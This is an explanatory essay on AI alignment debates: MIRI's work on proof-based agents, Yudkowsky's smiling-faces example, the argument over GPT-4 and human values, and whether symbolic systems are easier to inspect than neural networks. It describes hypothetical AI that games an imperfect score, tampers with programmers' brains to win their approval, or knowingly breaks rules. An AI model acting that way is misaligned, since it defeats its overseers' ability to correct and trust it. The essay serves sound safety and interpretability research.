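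The difficulty is specific to agents that require proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that it does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents would preserve their goals, but the paper sketches some basic results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility.

An agent that acts only on proofs manipulates symbols, whereas a neural network produces outputs without first proving anything. But MIRI did not claim that real minds work by proof. It compared its method with Claude Shannon's 1950 paper, which explained how a computer could play perfect chess given enough time to search every line of play. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion decades later, did not search every line, but its designers built on the same ideas. The comparison is fair only if advanced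 AI approximates MIRI's ideal agents as Deep Blue approximated Shannon's procedure, and it is doubtful that language models do.

One programmer with long experience around machine learning said in an online discussion that MIRI's papers from the 2010s had a "Cyc smell". Another participant replied that Yudkowsky had criticised Cyc and semantic networks for years and preferred a Bayesian approach, which reasons with probabilities. The programmer accepted the correction but maintained that MIRI had assumed people could make the inner workings of intelligence mostly legible. This may be possible for a simple spam filter, which adds up the evidence from individual words. But a program that recognises objects uses large matrices that nobody can read to turn numbers from a camera into a probability that the image shows an apple.

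The restated complaint is much more accurate. But MIRI's preference was partly a judgement about safety rather than a forecast. According to Bensinger, its researchers thought nobody could make deep learning safe, so they looked for an alternative. They expected to fail but thought it was worth trying.

### The smiling faces

One contributor to a later online discussion traced MIRI's pessimism to GOFAI. In this account, early writers imagined an AI that ran on pure logic and obeyed its instructions exactly as written. They couldn't write instructions without loopholes, so they despaired of alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals people intend.

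One of Yudkowsky's best-known examples doesn't fit this account. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed training a machine to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then using what it learned as the goal of a more powerful AI. Yudkowsky imagined a neural network that had learned to tell smiling faces from frowning ones. If the network also classified tiny pictures of smiley faces as smiling, a superintelligent AI that took its goal from the network might fill the galaxy with them.

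For example, suppose the network gives a real smile a score of 0.99 and a microscopic picture of one 0.90 (both numbers are invented), and the AI maximizes the total score. If it can make a billion pictures from the material in one person, their total score is about 900 million times that of the person's smile. During development the AI can't make these pictures, so it appears to work well.

Hibbard objected that an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy would be able to tell a smiley face from a human face. It would, but in Yudkowsky's example the AI's goal is whatever the trained network scores highly, and knowing the difference does not change that goal. Yudkowsky added that even a million labelled images might not teach the network to exclude every tiny smiley face. If they did, the AI might still produce as many realistic smiling faces as it could, which nobody wants either.

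Richard Loosemore, in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, argued that such stories assume a particular design, which he called Canonical Logical AI. It stores statements made of symbols with clear meanings, derives new statements by logic and chooses actions by expected utility. He accused Yudkowsky and others of also assuming a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", under which the AI never doubts a conclusion, despite evidence that its reasoning has gone wrong. Loosemore argued that a truly intelligent machine would know that its concepts were vague and its reasoning fallible, so it would reconsider when its makers protested. He preferred systems closer to connectionism, in which many simple elements adjust to each other until they satisfy a large number of weak constraints. He counted humans as about seven billion working examples of this design, and counted no working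 examples of a general intelligence based on logic.

His description does not fit the smiling-faces example well, because the goal in that example is a trained network. The AI also does not need to believe it is infallible. It can know what its makers wanted without having that as its goal, like the AI in Bostrom's story of the sponsor. Bensinger summed up this reply in the title of an essay, "The genie knows, but doesn't care".

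Loosemore also wanted the AI to check its plans with the programmers. Yudkowsky had suggested this in 2011, but had warned that an AI that maximised the programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asked why the AI would not consult them first. The two were discussing different designs. An AI that must ask before every action would have to ask about the rewiring, whereas an AI that seeks the highest approval score has a reason to tamper with the people who give it. Loosemore's rule resembles the conditions in Weld and Etzioni's planner, and somebody would have to make sure it covered every way of influencing the programmers' answer.

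The danger in the example comes from powerfully maximising an imperfect score, which either a programmer or a training process could supply. This lends some support to Loosemore's alternative, because an error in one constraint may do less damage if a machine's motives are spread over many weak constraints.

### Language models and human values

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett made a narrower criticism. He distinguished two tasks: producing a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person, and getting an AI to maximise that function. In his reading, MIRI had expected both to be hard. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, could already distinguish good outcomes from bad ones fairly reliably and give its judgements in plain text, so he concluded that the first task was easier than MIRI had thought. He did not accuse MIRI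 of believing that AI would never understand human values.

Barnett's evidence includes a story by Yudkowsky about a person who wishes for his mother to be farther from the centre of a burning building. A device that grants wishes literally might throw her out of the building. GPT-4 generally did what people meant by such a request. Barnett also quotes MIRI's 2017 research agenda, which counts against the theory that MIRI was thinking of GOFAI. The agenda compares human intentions with cats in photographs. Nobody can write a rule that identifies either, but a machine might learn to identify them from training data. MIRI was therefore not relying on direct specification, Bostrom's term for writing goals out explicitly.

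Defenders of MIRI replied that "human values" had meant what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, which GPT-4 cannot report. Barnett considered this standard unreasonable, and pointed out that the burning building story is about judgements people already make. His argument is the stronger one. Bensinger also admitted that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language so well before it could do general science as well as people can.

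A stronger reply is that a function may give sensible answers to ordinary questions and still go wrong when a powerful AI searches for the outcome the function scores highest. The smiling faces example has the same problem, but with a much worse classifier. Barnett's argument does not resolve it, since he did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values or that getting an AI to maximise them is easy.

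Quintin Pope's *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) argues that human values are not especially complex and that deep learning can align AI with them. A MIRI employee has since replied to critics that the choice between symbolic AI and deep learning never mattered to the main argument, which is that any AI powerful enough to end all wars or greatly extend human life would be hard to make safe, and harder still if nobody understands how it works. That is a reasonable argument for concern, but it doesn't justify near certainty of disaster. The probability that a trained system acquires dangerous goals depends on how training shapes goals, and Pope and Yudkowsky disagree about that.

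In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett thought it more plausible that GPT-4's good behaviour had generalised naturally from training than that GPT-4 merely predicted human morality without caring about it. He granted that the same might not hold for AI smarter than people, but still counted GPT-4 as significant evidence that alignment would be easy.

A model that breaks a rule may have misunderstood it or knowingly ignored it. To find out which, testers could ask the model whether a particular shortcut is allowed, then compare its answer with what it does when the shortcut is available. If the two agree, the model both understands and follows the rule, at least in tests.

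## Are symbolic and neuro-symbolic systems easier to inspect?

MIRI wanted advanced AI to have parts that people understand, and symbolic AI seems to offer that. A person can read its rules, follow a deduction line by line and sometimes prove that the program will never take a particular action. With a neural network, interpretability researchers have to work out after training what the internal parts represent and how they produce behaviour. The advantage of symbols is obvious in a three-line program, but people disagree about how much of it would remain in a symbolic program that could do what language models do.

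### Reasoning that an auditor can follow

In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), Lenat and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of deep learning, argued for the kind of reasoning that Cyc does. They listed 16 properties that future AI should have, and argued that language models fall short because they are trained to give plausible answers, which are not always correct. A program that deduces its answers from curated facts and rules keeps its full line of reasoning, and can record the source of the knowledge behind each step. If such a program wrongly advised a pharmacist to withhold a drug, an auditor could find the rule responsible, see who supplied it and correct it. A language model can also write out reasons, but they may not match the computation that produced its answer.

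Symbolic programs usually have to give up some expressiveness for speed. Many use a knowledge graph, which stores simple links such as "a box is a container" but is poor at representing statements like "Anna believes that nobody has moved the box". Lenat and Marcus reported that Cyc worked around this tradeoff and could reason in real time in higher-order logic, which allows statements about properties and relations as well as about objects. They thought any trustworthy general AI would have to combine symbolic reasoning with language models.

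Few researchers outside Lenat's company, Cycorp, have taken up Cyc. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes their reception of it as "lukewarm", possibly because the system is closed. The paper proposes a different reasoner that starts from a question and works backwards through the rules that might answer it. Outsiders also can't check the source of a rule in a closed knowledge base, which is a problem for the argument about auditing.

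*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers of sufficiently capable or risky AI should have to show that their systems meet safety standards at least as strict as the high standards for critical infrastructure. Its proposal goes beyond recording the AI's reasoning and has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the AI will stay within the specification if the world behaves as the model predicts. The AI itself may be a neural network, so this is a neuro-symbolic design in which the other parts are readable but the network is not. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, based its Safeguarded AI programme on a related idea, arguing that most current safety work leaves the structure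 of pretrained models unchanged and brings only incremental benefits.

Weld and Etzioni's planner was a small version of this design. Its descriptions of commands served as the world model, and its *dont-disturb* conditions served as the safety specification. The newer proposal has the same main weakness on a much larger scale, because a proof covers only what is in the model. Probabilities can represent some of the uncertainty in a world model, but somebody still has to judge whether the model includes the things that could go wrong.

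Such proofs are practical for small systems. In 2018 Osbert Bastani and colleagues trained neural networks on simple games and control tasks, then trained decision trees (branching series of yes-or-no questions) to copy the networks. They proved that one of the trees would never lose a toy version of the video game Pong. However, the tree received the ball's position and speed as numbers, so it did not have to find the ball in a picture.

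Even a program that anyone can read may be hard to predict. One participant in an online discussion of Yudkowsky's views cited the Collatz conjecture, which concerns a three-line program that halves a whole number if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats. Starting from 7, the program reaches 1 after 16 steps. The conjecture that every positive starting number reaches 1 has resisted proof for decades. The participant concluded that engineers should use only methods that produce provable programs, rather than build something by any means available and try to secure it later. That is a good argument for symbolic design wherever a symbolic program can do the job.

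### The sprinkler, the rain and the pavement

The best-known objection is *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth. His example is a small Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached. In it, the season affects the chances that it rains and that somebody runs the sprinkler. Rain or the sprinkler can make the pavement wet, which makes it slippery.

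Some invented numbers show how a program reasons with the diagram. Suppose that in the current season it rains on 30% of days, that the sprinkler runs on 20% of days regardless of the rain, and that either one always wets the pavement. The pavement is then wet on 44% of days:

P(wet) = 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44

P(rain | wet) = 0.3 / 0.44 ≈ 0.68

If the program observes a wet pavement, it raises the probability of rain from 30% to 68%. If it then learns that the sprinkler was on, it lowers the probability back to 30%, because the sprinkler is enough to explain the water. This reasoning is sensible and easy for a person to follow.

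Wentworth then replaced the names with random strings. The table illustrates this with made-up strings, alongside another situation that he said the same mathematics could describe.

| Original name | Random string | Another use of the same network |
|---|---|---|
| Season | q7f | Season |
| Sprinkler | m3z | Room temperature |
| Rain | x5b | Exercise |
| Wet pavement | k2w | Quality of sleep |
| Slippery pavement | t8d | Productivity the next day |

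The program still computes 0.68, but now as the probability of x5b given k2w, and a reader cannot tell whether that is about rain or exercise. Wentworth concluded that the names had only made the network look interpretable. He takes interpretability to mean connecting the internal parts of a system to things in the world, and naming a node does not establish that connection. A researcher would have to test whether a node called "tree" responds to trees, just as they would test an unnamed neuron. He suggested that people were lucky deep learning was winning, because nobody can mistake unlabelled numbers for something they understand.

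Drew McDermott, who later called GOFAI a myth, had given a similar warning in 1976, when he complained that AI researchers gave parts of their programs wishful names, such as UNDERSTAND for a main loop. He advised them to call such a loop G0034 instead and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something. Yudkowsky made the same complaint with his phrase "suggestively named LISP tokens", which Wentworth borrowed.

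In 2008 Yudkowsky called a neural network "more analyzable" than a logic program. In a logic program, a person decides that Socrates is human and types in the statement, so the difficult part of the thinking happens in that person's head, where nobody can inspect it. A neural network that recognises people does more of that thinking on the computer, where a researcher can look at it. Yudkowsky was right about where the thinking happens, but a researcher can look at a calculation without understanding it. Yudkowsky later described deep learning systems as giant inscrutable matrices.

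The objection also applies to guaranteed safety. Suppose a verifier proves that no plan the AI adopts will make HARM(person) true. The proof rules out mistakes in the deduction but not mistakes about what the symbols stand for. It would be equally valid if HARM were called x9, and it doesn't show that the world model marks every real injury as HARM.

Labels can mislead people about neural networks too. Researchers often use sparse autoencoders, additional networks that re-express the activity inside a language model as a combination of a few features from a large set. Automated tools then write a description of each feature and score how well it fits. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the method to models with random weights, which had learned nothing. In many settings, the usual scores were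 similar for these models and trained ones. A convincing description of a feature is thus weak evidence that the model has learned the concept. As Wentworth said, unlabelled numbers make people's ignorance obvious, but labelling the numbers removes this advantage.

### What structure adds

In a comment on Wentworth's post, Alex Khripin replied that the named variables in a hand-built system usually get their values from simple sources. The program might look up the season in a calendar and read the sprinkler's state from a sensor on its valve. Someone who lost the names could recover them by tracing each value to its source. A deep network may learn to override the sensor when other evidence contradicts it, which protects the network against a faulty sensor but makes it harder to tell what the result depends on.

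Khripin also described a crude tree detector that looks for green pixels. Anyone who reads the rule can predict that it will miss bare trees in winter. By Wentworth's definition the detector is not interpretable, because it does not reliably detect trees, so its name is wrong. But an inspector usually wants to know in advance when a system will fail. The green-pixel rule makes that easy, and Wentworth's definition leaves out this benefit of explicit rules.

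Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agreed with Wentworth's main point but thought the title too strong. He argued that if one method solves a problem with 5 unlabelled parameters and deep learning needs 5,000, the smaller model is clearly easier to understand. If the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion, the ratio is the same, but people can understand neither model. Byrnes expected symbolic or probabilistic systems with general intelligence to have at least millions of parts, most of them learned from data rather than named by a programmer. Another commenter doubted that probabilistic models would usually be much smaller than neural networks. They can be small when scientists already understand the process, as in a physics experiment, or when the data are too noisy to support a detailed model. Otherwise, this commenter expected them to need about as many parameters as a neural network.

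Explicitly designed structure can make a system easier to inspect even when its parts have no names. One participant argued that a program using a Bayesian network has to combine the local probabilities by a known procedure, which limits the kinds of computation it can do. A neural network has few such limits, so an inspector has more places to search for something dangerous. If researchers discovered that a neural network was carrying out Bayesian inference on some huge diagram, they would consider it great progress, even if they couldn't read the diagram. A designer who builds the system that way already has that knowledge.

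Tan Zhi Xuan, who posts as xuan and is now a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, pointed to large symbolic models that people already use. Tan's examples were the Unity game engine, which models the physical world, Pixar's RenderMan, which models how light forms an image, and GLEAMviz, which simulates epidemics. No one person understands every detail of these programs, but Tan considered them useful and far more interpretable than learned neural models. Tan later co-wrote the proposal for guaranteed safe AI.

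These are good examples because they are large and they work. But hand-written software can lose its order when it is large and written in haste. The blog post *systems that defy understanding* describes programs that grow quickly under commercial pressure. Their designers start with a firm rule, such as requiring every change to pass through a single log, then allow an exception for speed and a few more to meet deadlines, until the rule no longer holds. Wentworth added that variables in ordinary programs often stop matching what their names suggest, which causes many common bugs.

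People also wrote the game engine, whereas a general AI would have to learn most of what it knows. Tan hoped that learning methods could write readable programs. A 2015 system by Brenden Lake and colleagues does this for handwritten characters, which it represents as programs that draw pen strokes. Tan said that the system's programs have a readable structure, and that language models might add readable names afterwards. Byrnes accepted the example but doubted that the approach would scale to a model of the whole world, which might be a billion times more complicated. He asked how anyone would find English names for the intuitions that the physicist Edward Witten uses to think about mathematics.

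The other difficulty is that explicit methods may not perform as well as neural networks. A researcher in program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs, cited a method that had matched the best character-by-character language models of its day but, when asked, did not know of any such method that had kept up with the best current models. Another commenter noted that programs without neural networks had beaten neural ones in a 2021 competition to play NetHack, a complicated dungeon game. Both results are several years old and show that explicit methods could compete on particular tasks, which is much less than general intelligence requires.

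### Is the complexity unavoidable?

In 2026 a commenter in another online discussion argued that readable general AI had never been possible. The commenter considered even expert systems inscrutable, since a user who asked how the program had reached its answer would get a list of the rules it had applied but could not find out why those rules were right.

The computer scientist William Clancey pointed out in 1983 that the medical expert system MYCIN had a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight, but didn't contain the reason for it, which is that the drug can stain growing teeth. A doctor who knows the reason may decide to accept stained teeth to save a child's life. Still, a doctor could read MYCIN's rule and look up the reason, which is much easier than finding such a rule in a neural network.

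The commenter's larger argument compared AI with office software. Microsoft Windows and Office together have something like 400 million lines of code, whereas the typesetting program TeX produces beautiful books with a tiny fraction of that. TeX can be compact because its users have to learn strict rules, while Word has to handle whatever people do and so needs code for an enormous number of special cases. The commenter thought that a model of human language needed its hundreds of millions of parameters for the same reason, since most of the world consists of particular facts that no elegant theory can compress.

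Language models clearly contain a vast number of particular facts. But the match between 400 million lines and the size of a small GPT-2 model (an OpenAI language model from 2019) is poor evidence, because a line of code and a numerical weight are different things and later models are far larger. Another participant replied that Microsoft could build Word only because its programmers reused simple components, such as parsers, and that most of the messy details matter only locally, so a programmer can change one part of Word without knowing the rest.

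Another reply was that researchers have found clean mathematics inside neural networks. Some language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle, which suits arithmetic that starts again after seven. If Monday is day 1, for example, four days after Friday is 5 + 4 − 7 = 2, or Tuesday. The person who gave this example admitted that the rest of GPT-2 was still a "huge murky mess". The discovery shows that some of the apparent disorder is structure that people hadn't yet understood, but it doesn't show how much.

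*Research Agenda*, a plan for building world models that people can read, cites the human mind as proof that a rich model can be readable, since people can interpret their own concepts. One critic said people can't do this for most of what they know as skilled practitioners. Haugeland's view that vocabulary is a skill supports the critic, since people can name their concepts without being able to explain how they apply them.

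### The price of a readable network

Developers can also train a neural network under constraints that make it easier to read. In 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which nearly all the weights were zero, so that each unit had few connections. One model had to close a piece of text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that had opened it. The researchers could trace the whole procedure, in which a few units detected a quotation mark and registered whether it was single or double, and a later step copied that information to the end of the text. Across their tasks, the set of parts needed for a given behaviour was about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

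One commenter estimated that training would take 100 to 1,000 times the usual computing power. The commenter also thought that a weak constraint would leave the network almost as messy as before, while a strong one would cripple it.

One of the method's developers called the estimate quite pessimistic, because the team had focused on making the method work and had put little effort into efficiency. The developer thought the gap could shrink a lot, but that the method would probably never match the best ordinary training. A readable model about as capable as GPT-3 would still be very valuable for studying how such systems work, even if nobody used it as a product.

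The commenter hoped researchers could escape the dilemma by learning how knowledge was organised in a readable model. They might then build that organisation into later models, making them both clearer and cheaper to train. The developer doubted this too, and expected the same effort to improve efficiency far more if spent on ordinary capabilities research.
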